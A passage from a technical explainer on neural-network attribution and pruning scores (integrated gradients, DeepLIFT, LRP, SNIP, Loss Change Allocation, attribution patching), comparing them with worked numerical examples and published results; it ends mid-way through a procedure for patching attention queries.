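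Computed directly, the formula needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input number, at every step of the path. This scaled so badly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that most of the work is unnecessary. When t increases by dt, each input number changes by (xᵢ − xᵢ′)·dt. The sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ′)·∂h/∂xᵢ is therefore simply dh/dt, the rate at which the unit's own activation changes along the path. The formula becomes

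conductance = −∫₀¹ (∂L/∂h)·(dh/dt) dt.

They call this version neuron integrated gradients. To approximate it, they run the network on n evenly spaced inputs along the path, multiply the derivative at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, and add up the products. With n = 1, this is the derivative times the distance to the baseline, which gives 0 for both units in the saturated state. With n = 10, the scores are 0.8 and 0.16, and with n = 100, they are 0.83 and 0.166.

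By completeness, the scores should add up to the true total, so comparing the two sums checks whether there are enough steps. Here the true total is 1, and the ten-step scores add up to 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for integrated gradients. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the total, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

A straight line between two inputs does not generally produce a straight line between the activations. If unit 2 reaches its full activation of 0.2 before unit 1 begins to rise, the conductances are 0.8 for unit 1 and 0.2 for unit 2. If unit 1 rises first, they are 1 and 0, even though the activations at both ends of the path are the same. Conductance therefore depends on how the earlier layers process dimmed pictures, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

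### Altering the backward pass

Other methods account for saturation without a path, by changing a rule in back-propagation. When ordinary back-propagation passes through a unit with total input z and output f(z), it multiplies by the slope f′(z). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. In its basic form, it divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to z. This is equivalent to replacing the slope with the ratio f(z)/z and multiplying by the activation at the end.

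In the example, z = 1 − h₁ − h₂ and f(z) = max(0, z). In the unsaturated state, basic LRP divides the loss of 0.3 into 1 for the constant, −0.5 for unit 1 and −0.2 for unit 2. With their signs changed, the two units' shares equal their derivative scores. In the saturated state, the loss is 0, so both units get 0. The two methods agree because, for a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a ReLU network, basic LRP therefore has the same problem with saturation as the derivative score.

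DeepLIFT, the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares the network's activations with those on a baseline input. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the two changes from the baseline:

(f(z) − f(z₀)) / (z − z₀)

With both activations at zero, z₀ = 1 and the loss is 1. In the saturated state, z = −0.2 and the loss is 0, so the ratio is (0 − 1)/(−0.2 − 1) = 0.833. Multiplying by the distances gives scores of 0.833 and 0.167. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, but this method needs only a single backward pass. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, describes the calculation for deeper networks. A unit receives credit through every unit it feeds, in proportion to its share of that unit's change from the baseline, and the contributions add up to the change in the output.

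With more layers, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can disagree, because DeepLIFT's ratios depend on how the network breaks a calculation into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that show this:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks produce the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule assigns the inputs attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the upper network but 2 and −1 in the lower one. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

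*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the principle of implementation invariance, which requires scores to depend only on the function the network computes. Hidden units are part of the implementation, so their scores cannot be entirely independent of it. But it is reasonable to expect an earlier unit's score to stay the same when the later layers are rewritten without changing what they compute. Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT predicted the effect of removing units better than neuron integrated gradients did on a digit classifier, but they cite DeepLIFT's failure to meet this expectation as a reason not to prefer it everywhere.

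### What each score costs

The table gives the scores of units 1 and 2, in that order, for a baseline of zero and activations that grow in proportion along the path. The amounts of computation are for scoring every unit in the network on one example, where n is the number of steps.

| Score | Unsaturated | Saturated | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured removal effect | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8, 0 | 1 forward, plus 1 more for each unit |
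| Bare derivative | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Derivative × activation | 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Derivative × distance to baseline | 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 1 backward, 1 forward, plus 1 forward if the baseline comes from another input |
| Internal influence on a path | 1, 1 | 0.833, 0.833 | n forward, n backward |
| Neuron integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.833, 0.167 | n + 1 forward, n backward |
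| Basic LRP | 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 1 forward, 1 altered backward |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.833, 0.167 | 2 forward, 1 altered backward |

Running times also depend on the software. In the digit-classifier experiment of Shrikumar and colleagues, derivative times distance took 14 seconds and DeepLIFT with its default settings took 15. Neuron integrated gradients took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 with 100. Ten times as many steps only about doubled the time, probably because the program processed all the steps for each image in one batch.

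### How the baseline changes the question

In the unsaturated state, unit 2 scores 0.2 against a baseline of zero. If its activation is 0.2 on every input, its average is also 0.2, and it scores 0 against that average. Both scores are correct, but they predict the effects of different edits. Zero is the right baseline if an engineer only deletes the unit. If the engineer also adds the unit's average contribution to the next layer's biases, the right baseline is the average, because this has the same effect as fixing the unit at its average.

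A baseline from another input can be higher or lower than the current activation. Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 0.9 on the other input. Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 gives a score of −0.4, an estimated fall in loss of 0.4. But the loss is only 0.3 and cannot go below zero, so the true fall is 0.3. Larger changes in activation are more likely to cross a bend like this in the loss. Nanda found the approximation good for the outputs of most individual components but poor for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output.

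A unit's score also depends on whether one takes the derivative in the clean run or the corrupted run. Nanda takes it in the corrupted run and estimates the effect of copying in one clean activation. In the example, let (0, 0) be the corrupted state and the saturated state (1, 0.2) the clean one. At (0, 0) the slope is −1, so the estimated benefits are 1 for unit 1 and 0.2 for unit 2. Both are exact, since unit 1 alone lowers the loss from 1 to 0 and unit 2 alone lowers it to 0.8. The derivative in the clean run gave both units a score of zero. The derivative in the corrupted run is the right one for finding out whether restoring a unit is enough to repair that run, and the derivative in the clean run is right for finding out whether the clean run depends on the unit. The two answers differ most when either of two units would be enough to repair the run on its own.

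Conductance and DeepLIFT use a whole input as the baseline, so each unit's baseline value is its output on that input. A unit with a positive bias may be active even on a black image. Its score then reflects the effect of the change from that activation, which can be quite different from the effect of setting the unit to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input on which the network's output is close to zero, but they add that this isn't enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If this picture were the baseline, the scores for a picture of an elephant could reflect features of the microscope. The baseline should therefore contain no signal, as with a black picture or random noise. Black may show edges more cleanly, but the formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that is already black, even in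 a picture of a black cat, because its distance to the baseline is zero.

For text, they set the word vectors to zero. No actual word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* leaves open how to compute a good baseline from data. One response, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), is to use a distribution of baselines, as ExpectedGradient and DeepSHAP do. The investigator then doesn't have to defend a single baseline, but must still choose which inputs make up the distribution.

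### When the first-order score is exact

A unit's first-order score equals its removal effect if the loss changes linearly as the unit moves from its actual value to its baseline value, with every other unit held at its actual activation. In the unsaturated state, removing unit 1 lowers the sum of the activations from 0.7 to 0.2. The slope of the loss changes only where the sum is 1, which is outside this range, so the score is exact.

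In the saturated state, removing unit 1 lowers the sum from 1.2 to 0.2. The loss doesn't change over the first 0.2 of this drop, then rises by 0.8 over the rest. The derivative at the starting point is zero, so unit 1's score is zero and misses this increase. Removing unit 2 lowers the sum from 1.2 to 1, where the bend is, so the loss doesn't change and a score of zero is exact.

The next term of the Taylor series adds a correction for curvature:

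L(b) − L(h) ≈ −(h − b)·∂L/∂h + ½(h − b)²·∂²L/∂h²

Adding the second-order term doesn't help in the saturated state, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the bend and the estimate for unit 1 remains zero. Molchanov and colleagues left the term out partly on the grounds that ReLU units tend to make it small. That is true at most points, but a second derivative of zero at the current activation doesn't rule out a bend between that activation and the baseline.

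The correction works better on a smooth curve. If the example's loss is changed to (1 − h₁ − h₂)², the slope at (0.5, 0.2) is −0.6 for both units, so the first-order scores are 0.3 and 0.12. The true removal effects are 0.55 and 0.16. Adding the second-order terms, 0.25 and 0.04, to the scores gives these effects exactly, because this loss has no higher-order terms. At (0.8, 0.2), the loss is at its minimum and both first-order scores are zero, but the second-order terms give the correct removal effects of 0.64 and 0.04. Curvature takes more computation than slope. In Molchanov and colleagues' software, scoring by the second-order method of *Optimal Brain Damage* took 30 times as long as their own score, although they note that a better implementation might take only 50% longer.

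Even if each unit's score is exact, the scores may not sum to the effect of removing several units together. With the squared loss at (0.5, 0.2), removing both units raises the loss by 0.91, while the effects of removing each alone sum to 0.71. The 0.2 difference is the interaction between the units, h₁·h₂·∂²L/∂h₁∂h₂ = 0.5 × 0.2 × 2. Removing unit 2 raises the loss by 0.16 if unit 1 is still present, but by 0.36 after unit 1 is removed.

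## Averaging the score over examples and training steps

A derivative score is computed for one example and one setting of the weights. A ranking needs a single number for each unit, so it has to combine the scores from many examples. The weights also change at every training step, and a ranking can use the scores from a single step, the last few steps or the whole run.

### Keeping or dropping the sign

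The obvious way to combine scores across examples is to average them with their signs kept. If each score is accurate, this average equals the change in average loss after removing the unit. But a unit that matters a great deal can average zero if it helps on half the examples and does equal harm on the rest. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents this cancellation. Here are four invented units, scored on four examples.

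| Unit | Scores on the four examples | Signed average | Average absolute value | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| D | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The signed average would remove unit D first, since removing it lowers the loss on every example, and unit A next. The absolute average makes A the most important of the four units and would remove B first, even though B helps on every example. Squaring the scores also makes B the least important, but C becomes the most important because one large score outweighs several moderate ones.

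The signed average is the right one for predicting the average loss. The other two measure how much the loss on individual examples moves in either direction, which is closer to how much the network's behaviour changes. An engineer might reasonably delete A, but a researcher studying what the network does with different inputs would want to look at it first.

The order of averaging and taking the absolute value also matters. Training software normally returns the derivative of a whole batch's loss with respect to a weight or gate, in which derivatives of opposite sign from different examples have already cancelled. Taking the absolute value afterwards gives unit A a score of zero again. Molchanov and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value for each example before averaging.

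In *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning*, Sapkota and Bhattarai (2023) argue for averaging absolute or squared scores because removing a harmful unit still changes the function the network computes. They tried both on image classifiers, using between two and 50,000 examples to compute the scores, and report better pruning than with earlier scores in most settings. They describe the 2016 score as a signed average, which doesn't match its published formula, so their results are not clear evidence against the original version.

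In their other, more informative experiment, they replaced the derivative of the loss at the network's output with random numbers, scaled so that every example counted equally, and propagated those backwards. Pruning worked about as well, even though this method used no labels. This suggests that the ranking depended mostly on how strongly each unit affects the output, and much less on whether it moves the output towards the right answer. That is fine for pruning, but it is a concern for anyone who treats a high score as evidence of a unit's role in the task.

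### Why the spread of the scores is informative

Cancellation is worst at the end of training, when the signed total approaches zero for every unit, including useful ones (ignoring weight decay). For example, suppose the answer to some question is "yes" in 73.1% of cases, and nothing in the input shows which cases. A well-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 73.1%. Suppose also that a single unit produces this preference by raising the logit of "yes" by 1.

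The unit's derivative score is 0.269 when the answer is "yes" and −0.731 when it is "no". The average score, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is exactly zero. Yet without the unit, the model would give each answer 50%, and the average loss would rise by 0.111, from 0.582 to 0.693.

Molchanov and colleagues defend absolute values with an argument about variance. Let y be the product h·∂L/∂h on one example. Even when its average has fallen to zero, y still varies between examples. If it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

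average of |y| = σ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

The average of the absolute scores therefore measures their spread, which doesn't go to zero when their mean does. Molchanov and colleagues say that this average is proportional to the variance, but their formula makes it proportional to the standard deviation. They state only that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, but the factor of 0.80 requires a normal distribution.

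The scores of real units can be far from normally distributed, since many ReLU units output zero on most inputs. If a unit's y is 1 on 1% of examples, −1 on another 1%, and zero on the rest, its standard deviation is 0.14 but its average absolute value is only 0.02. A second unit with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an average absolute value of 0.04, so it ranks higher by that measure. The average squared values are 0.02 for the first unit and 0.0025 for the second, so the first ranks well ahead when the scores are squared.

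Squaring the derivative has a further justification when the loss is cross-entropy. If, for each input, the correct answers occur as often as the model predicts, the average squared derivative with respect to a gate equals the average second derivative. The remaining terms cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. At the end of training the slope is zero, so removing the unit changes the loss by roughly half the average second derivative, which equals half the average squared score. In the yes-or-no example this gives 0.098, while the true effect is 0.111. The estimate is less accurate when the model's probabilities are wrong or when removing the unit takes the loss beyond the range where a quadratic curve fits.

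Molchanov and colleagues also tested whether a channel should count as important if removing it lowers the loss. They took a VGG-16 network trained to recognise bird species, removed each channel in turn and measured the change in loss. They then compared pruning in order of the signed change with pruning in order of the absolute change, without retraining or measuring again. Using the absolute change preserved training accuracy better, which surprised them. They reasoned that removing one channel may lower the loss, but a series of large changes makes the network unstable.

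This experiment used the absolute value of the change in total loss, while their score averages absolute values over individual examples. For unit A in the table, the first is 0 and the second is 0.5. Even so, the two rankings agreed fairly well on the bird network. The average rank correlation within layers was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the second-order score of *Optimal Brain Damage*, the correlation was 0.59. On AlexNet, an older image network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, the correlation was 0.58 for both scores.

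### A running average over recent steps

Mozer and Smolensky found that the derivative with respect to the gate "fluctuates strongly in time". They got better results from a running average, which keeps 0.8 of its old value at each update and adds 0.2 of the new one:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × current score.

A score from k updates ago has a weight of 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ in this average, so its influence halves about every three updates. The latest five scores make up 67% of the total weight, the latest ten 89% and the latest twenty 99%. If the fluctuations at different steps are independent, the average reduces their standard deviation to a third, as a plain average of nine scores would. But when the true score rises steadily, the average lags four updates behind it.

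In a modern training run, the score fluctuates because each step uses a different batch of examples and because the weights change. Averaging over more steps removes more of the noise from the batches, but it also blurs the effect of the changing weights, which may reflect a real change in what the unit does. With batches of 128 images, nine batches contain 1,152 images, a small sample of CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training images in ten classes. To smooth as well as a plain average over a full pass of 391 batches, a running average would have to keep about 0.995 of its old value at each step, and it would then lag 195 steps behind.

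The running average can also bring cancellation back. If a unit's score alternates between +1 and −1, the average soon swings between only +0.11 and −0.11, whereas averaging the absolute scores would give 1. Someone who takes absolute values to stop examples from cancelling should therefore also take them before averaging over training steps.

### Scores from an untrained network

Pruning before training saves the most computation, because all of the training then runs on the smaller network. SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr published in 2019, does this for individual weights. It puts a gate on each weight instead of each unit and scores the weight by the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the gate, |w·∂L/∂w|, on one batch of examples. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights all at once and trains the rest. Because SNIP takes the absolute value after summing over the batch,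 positive and negative derivatives from different examples can cancel.

Pruning usually aims to preserve a trained network's performance, but SNIP prunes an untrained network, which performs at chance. Lee and colleagues keep a weight that has a large effect on the loss in either direction because they expect training to be able to use it. The derivative at the start of training is only indirect evidence for this prediction.

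In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues reproduced the method and found that it works moderately well. VGG-16 reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 97% of its weights removed, compared with 93.6% for the full network. On ImageNet, removing 80% of the weights of ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 71.2%. The original paper had reported smaller drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10, partly because its unpruned networks were less accurate.

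They then tested whether SNIP had found the right weights by keeping the same number of weights in each layer but choosing them at random. If SNIP had picked out important connections or neurons, this shuffling should have lowered the accuracy after training. Accuracy didn't fall on any of their main networks, and in some cases it rose. Drawing new random starting values for the surviving weights made no difference either. Only the number of weights that SNIP removed from each layer seemed to matter.

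Deleting the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest-scoring ones did lower accuracy. This reversal also changes how many weights each layer loses, so the drop fits the same explanation and isn't clear evidence that the scores identify good weights.

The same test gives a different result for a trained network. Deleting the smallest weights after training did not reduce ResNet-20's accuracy until 73.8% of its weights were gone. When the remaining weights were shuffled within each layer, the network kept full accuracy only until 49% were gone, so the choice of individual weights clearly mattered there.

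Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently reached the same conclusion and also tested whether the scores need real data. They computed the SNIP scores on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images. These networks were as accurate as those pruned with scores from real data, so the scores contributed very little information about the task.

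Su and colleagues then removed weights at random, without using scores, following a simple formula that keeps a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Network and share removed | SNIP | Random choice, fixed shares per layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 90% | 93.65 | 93.77 |
| VGG19, 95% | 93.39 | 93.42 |
| ResNet32, 90% | 92.81 | 92.97 |
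| ResNet32, 95% | 91.20 | 91.60 |
| ResNet32, 98% | 87.94 | 89.10 |

SNIP did slightly better in a few other comparisons, such as VGG19 on the 100-class version of the dataset with 90% or 95% removed. The random method is also partly based on SNIP, since Su and colleagues chose its formula after looking at the share of weights each layer kept under SNIP and two other methods. These shares affect accuracy. When the researchers reversed the formula so that deeper layers kept more, ResNet32's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance.

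These failures seem to come more from the timing than from the formula. Frankle and colleagues first trained networks, then applied SNIP, and then trained the pruned networks through the full schedule again. Pruning later gave higher final accuracy, and shuffling began to lower it. The change came after roughly 5,000 steps for ResNet-20, 10,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for ResNet-18, between 5% and 16% of their training schedules. Random pruning gave the same accuracy whenever it was applied, so the gain wasn't simply due to extra training.

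Scores from the very end of training were less impressive. Shuffling them made a substantial difference on ResNet-18, a slight one on ResNet-20 and hardly any on VGG-16. This may be because the batch derivative is small by then, as it must be near a stationary point. Frankle and colleagues don't test this explanation.

A later reply shows that a method can choose individual weights well at an early stage. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) gives each weight a probability of being kept and keeps the most probable ones. On ResNet-20, its choices beat shuffled versions of themselves, especially when few weights remained. The share of weights it kept in each layer was close to that of other methods, so the advantage came from the particular weights. But the paper accepts the earlier finding that scores like SNIP's can adequately optimise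 only the shares per layer. Theoretical results in *No Free Prune* (2024) also suggest that it may be impossible to find extremely small trainable networks without first training the full network on data, which would limit any early method.

### Adding up the whole run

If a score at one moment can mislead, it seems natural to add up the scores from the entire run. With the ordinary derivative score, this turns out to be pointless. In the idealised training that Tanaka and colleagues analysed, a weight's score is the rate at which half its square grows, so the scores add up to

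½·(final weight² − initial weight²),

which anyone can compute from the first and last weights, without any derivatives. A useful sum has to multiply the derivative by something other than the weight's current value.

Karnin (1990), in *A Simple Procedure for Pruning Back-Propagation Trained Neural Networks*, multiplied it by the weight's movement. He wanted to know how much the loss would rise if a trained weight went back to zero. Training doesn't visit that point, but it does take the weight from its starting value to its final one. So he added up −∂L/∂w times the change in w at every step, and stretched the result to cover the distance to zero:

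sensitivity = (sum of −∂L/∂w × change in w) × final w / (final w − initial w).

Ordinary training already produces all the values the calculation needs, so it adds almost no computation. The weak point is the stretching, which multiplies the sum by six for a weight that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and requires division by zero for one that ends where it started. All the other weights change during training too, so the slopes along the way are not those you would get by returning that weight alone to zero in the finished network.

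In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) leave out the stretching. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, divides the change in loss during training among the parameters (the weights and other trained numbers). A parameter's share for each step is the derivative of the loss times the parameter's movement, accumulated along the path from the old values to the new ones. A negative share means that the movement helped lower the loss. If computed exactly, the shares of all parameters over all steps add up to the final loss minus the initial loss. This is the completeness property of integrated gradients, with the initial network as the baseline.

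The shares can also be added up for a neuron, a channel or a layer. Lan and colleagues found that the movements of some entire layers raised the loss on balance. They suggest that such layers may lag behind the others in an oscillating training process. This finding doesn't justify deleting a layer, because the effect of a layer's movements doesn't show what would happen if the layer were removed.

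Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, apply the idea to a model's predictions and add the training examples. They cover AdamW, a common training algorithm that combines current gradients with earlier ones, rescales each parameter's step and applies weight decay. Their theorem divides a prediction as follows:

final prediction = initial prediction − (sum of influences over steps, parameters and training examples) − (sum of weight-decay terms over steps and parameters).

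Each influence is the product of two factors. The first is the derivative of the prediction with respect to a parameter, averaged along the straight line that the parameter follows during the step. The second is the part of the parameter's movement that came from one training example, including that example's delayed effect through earlier gradients. The formula can divide up a loss or a hidden unit's activation in the same way.

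The identity is exact, but any computation of it uses a finite number of points along each line. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification of three small networks. With 10 points, it matched a small transformer's classifications only 74.8% of the time. Eichin and colleagues contrast their method with Loss Change Allocation, which they call approximate, but both methods depend on numerical integration. The more important addition in their method is the link to individual training examples.

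Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that exact addition doesn't make the parts causal. AdamW rescales each step by a quantity that depends on all the examples, so an example's influence doesn't equal how much the prediction would have changed without that example in training. They tested the parameter scores by setting low-scoring weights of a small image network to zero. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, accuracy was comparable to that of an established method that retrains after each round of pruning, and the outputs stayed closer to the original network's than that method's outputs did.

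They also followed up one history with an intervention. A small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 113 memorised its training examples by about step 800 but did not answer all new ones correctly until step 1,939. The influences suggested that its middle layers had developed a reusable way of representing the numbers, and that the outer layers then adapted to it. When Eichin and colleagues copied the trained attention layer and the first linear layer into a fresh network, it generalised within 200 steps. Compared with the summed influences alone, this is much better evidence that those layers are important.

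The full calculation is too large for big models because it needs a number for every combination of step, parameter, example and output. Eichin and colleagues instead used 37 versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model saved during training. They simulated one training step from each and divided up the resulting change in loss, with very small numerical error. This accounts for the simulated steps, but not for the thousands of real steps between the saved versions.

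### Which network each score describes

A model with one weight shows how much the timings can differ. Let its prediction be the weight w, its target 1 and its loss (1 − w)². Training moves w smoothly from 0.1 to 1. Removing the weight at the end would raise the loss from 0 to 1, so the final removal effect is 1.

| Score | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative score at w = 0.1 | 0.18 | The initial network, where the removal effect is 0.19 |
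| Derivative score at w = 0.5 | 0.5 | The network halfway, where the removal effect is 0.75 |
| Derivative score at w = 1 | 0 | The slope in the final network, where the removal effect is 1 |
| All derivative scores added up | 0.495 | Growth in half the squared weight |
| Loss Change Allocation, sign reversed | 0.81 | The fall in loss during training |
| Karnin's sensitivity | 0.9 | An estimate of the final removal effect from the training path |

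ExPLAIND would divide the final prediction of 1 into 0.1 from the initial network and 0.9 from training. If the weight had started at 1, training would not have changed it. Loss Change Allocation would then give the weight a score of 0 and Karnin's formula would be undefined, although the network would depend on the weight just as much.

In larger networks, the opposite can happen, and a sum over the whole run can give a component a high score for work that it no longer does. In Yao and colleagues' study, for example, an early attention head had lost its role by the end of training. A running average would have dropped the head's earlier contribution after a few dozen steps, and a score from the untrained network could not have reflected it. To support a claim about the finished network, a researcher should compute the scores on the finished weights, or at least use scores accumulated during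 training only to choose which components to remove from the finished network to test the effect.

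## Checking the scores against exact removal

Removing every unit in turn takes too long on a large network, but removing a few hundred is usually affordable. That is enough for a spot check of the derivative scores:

1. Freeze the weights, and use the same examples, loss and baseline value as the scores do.
2. Choose the units to test. Take the highest scorers and a random sample of the rest, covering every layer and including units with scores near zero.
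3. Measure the removal effect of each unit in the sample, one at a time.
4. Compare the order of the scores with the order of the removal effects, and look for units with a low score and a large effect.
5. Plot the scores against the effects to see whether the sizes and signs match too.

Removing 200 units one at a time takes 201 passes through the examples, including one with the network intact. The sample should include low-scoring units because mistakes about them otherwise go unnoticed. Someone who studies the top 20 units will probably remove each of them and notice if one has no effect, but has no reason to go back to a unit that scored zero. If 1% of the low-scoring units are important, a random sample of 100 of them has a 63% chance of including at least one important unit, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

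The order of the scores and their sizes need to be compared with exact removal separately. The right order is enough for pruning from the bottom of the ranking, but a claim that one neuron accounts for a third of a behaviour depends on the sizes.

### The cue-salience task

Mozer and Smolensky made a comparison of this kind in their 1988 paper. They trained a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output on ten patterns. The output always agreed with input A, so the network needed only A. The other inputs agreed with the output to varying degrees. They then scored the input units and also removed them, averaging the values over 100 training runs.

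| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Removal effect | 5.36 | near 0 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Derivative score | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, so they make B look fairly important, although the network hardly needs it. The derivative score correctly singles out A, but its value is about 12 times too small. This is probably because the trained outputs lie on the flat part of the squashing function, and removing A moves them well away from it.

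Mozer and Smolensky describe the two profiles as qualitatively identical. That is true of the contrast between A and the other three inputs, but those three scores are too close to zero for their order to mean much. Pruning three of the four inputs by score would correctly leave A, but reading 0.46 as the expected rise in error would be badly wrong.

### Order and size in image networks

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) made a much larger comparison in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, a successor to the 2016 pruning paper. They define a unit's importance as the square of the change in loss when it is removed, and estimate it by squaring the first-order score. They compare their results with a "greedy oracle", which repeatedly measures the effect of removing each remaining unit and removes the one with the smallest effect.

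Even this oracle is approximate, because it chooses units greedily and the best set of ten units to remove may not include the best single one. Molchanov and colleagues tried every combination of the 16 filters in the first layer of a small network. The best combinations were not much better than the greedy choices when few filters were removed.

On ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the first-order score had a rank correlation of 0.924 with the oracle over all layers, though this figure depended on where the gate was placed. Adding second-order terms raised the correlation to 0.957. *Optimal Brain Damage* reached 0.901 and weight size 0.861.

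ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel so that its values over a batch have a standard mean and spread. When Molchanov and colleagues put their gates before this step instead of after it, the first-order correlation fell from 0.924 to 0.295. They attribute the drop to batch normalisation but don't derive it. If a gate halves a channel, batch normalisation doubles it again, so closing the gate slightly has almost no effect and the derivative summed over the batch is close to zero. Closing the gate completely, however, removes the channel's information, and rescaling can't restore it.

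The second-order score failed just as badly (0.286), as expected if the loss stays flat until the gate is almost shut. Scores that used each example's derivative separately still reached 0.900, because the derivatives cancel only when added across the batch.

For three larger networks trained on ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues compared first-order scores with the measured effects of removal on a few thousand images. They placed the gates after batch normalisation. In the table, a linear correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the effects.

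| Network | Rank correlation, all layers | Rank correlation within layers | Linear correlation, all layers | Rank correlation of weight size, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.925 | 0.587 |
| VGG11 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.967 | 0.300 |

Correlation ignores scale, so the linear correlations on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 are not enough to support Molchanov and colleagues' conclusion that they can "almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron". The cue-salience scores have a linear correlation of over 0.99 with the removal effects but are 12 times too small. On VGG11, the scores rank the neurons almost perfectly but have the weakest linear correlation of the three networks, so an accurate ranking doesn't guarantee accurate sizes in large networks either.

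A good result on one type of network may not carry over to another. The 2016 score had a rank correlation with exact removal of 0.968 on VGG11 but only 0.287 on ResNet-101. Within layers, the correlation was about 0.59 on both networks, so the failure on ResNet-101 came from comparing units in different layers, which a spot check of one layer would not have shown.

The check should also use the same form of the score as the selection. When Molchanov and colleagues squared the *Optimal Brain Damage* scores for ResNet-18, they agreed well with the oracle. Pruning the same network with the signed scores worked poorly, because it removed units with large negative values first.

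Finally, a check on the intact network is weak evidence about the scores after many removals. On ResNet-18, without retraining, rankings computed once at the start did clearly worse than rankings recomputed after each round of pruning, even when the rankings used exact removal effects. On ResNet-101, Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 units either all at once or 100 at a time with new scores each time, and retrained the network in both cases. Removing them all at once gave an error rate of 25.3%, 0.68 percentage points higher than removing them in steps.

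### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers usually count a neuron in a language model separately at each position in the text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons counted this way on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing each one exactly, by removing it, would take 2.7 billion forward passes for that single prompt.

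The exact test here is activation patching. For example, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", gives one component its activation from "City: Beijing, Country:", and measures the change in the loss on "Spain". Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference in activation by the derivative of the loss, which Kramár and colleagues take on the clean prompt.

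Kramár and colleagues use these estimates as a filter. They rank the components by estimated effect, then patch them from the top down to measure their actual effects. Because an overestimate wastes one forward pass while an underestimated component may never get tested, they concentrated on important components that the method misses, and found two common causes of these misses.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can copy from, which gives one attention score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much the head copies from each position. Attention is saturated when one position has nearly all the weight. The softmax is then almost flat, so small changes to a query or key have almost no effect on the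 weights.

Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The first position's attention weight is then 0.998. Patching the query changes the difference to −2, and the weight drops to 0.119, a change of −0.88. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a change of only −0.02.

The repair is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the derivative only for what comes after it. For queries, it works like this:

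1. Run the model on the other prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and the attention weights.
3. Compute the attention weights that the stored queries would produce with the clean keys.
4. Subtract the clean weights.
5. Multiply each difference by the derivative of the loss with respect to that attention weight, and add up the products.

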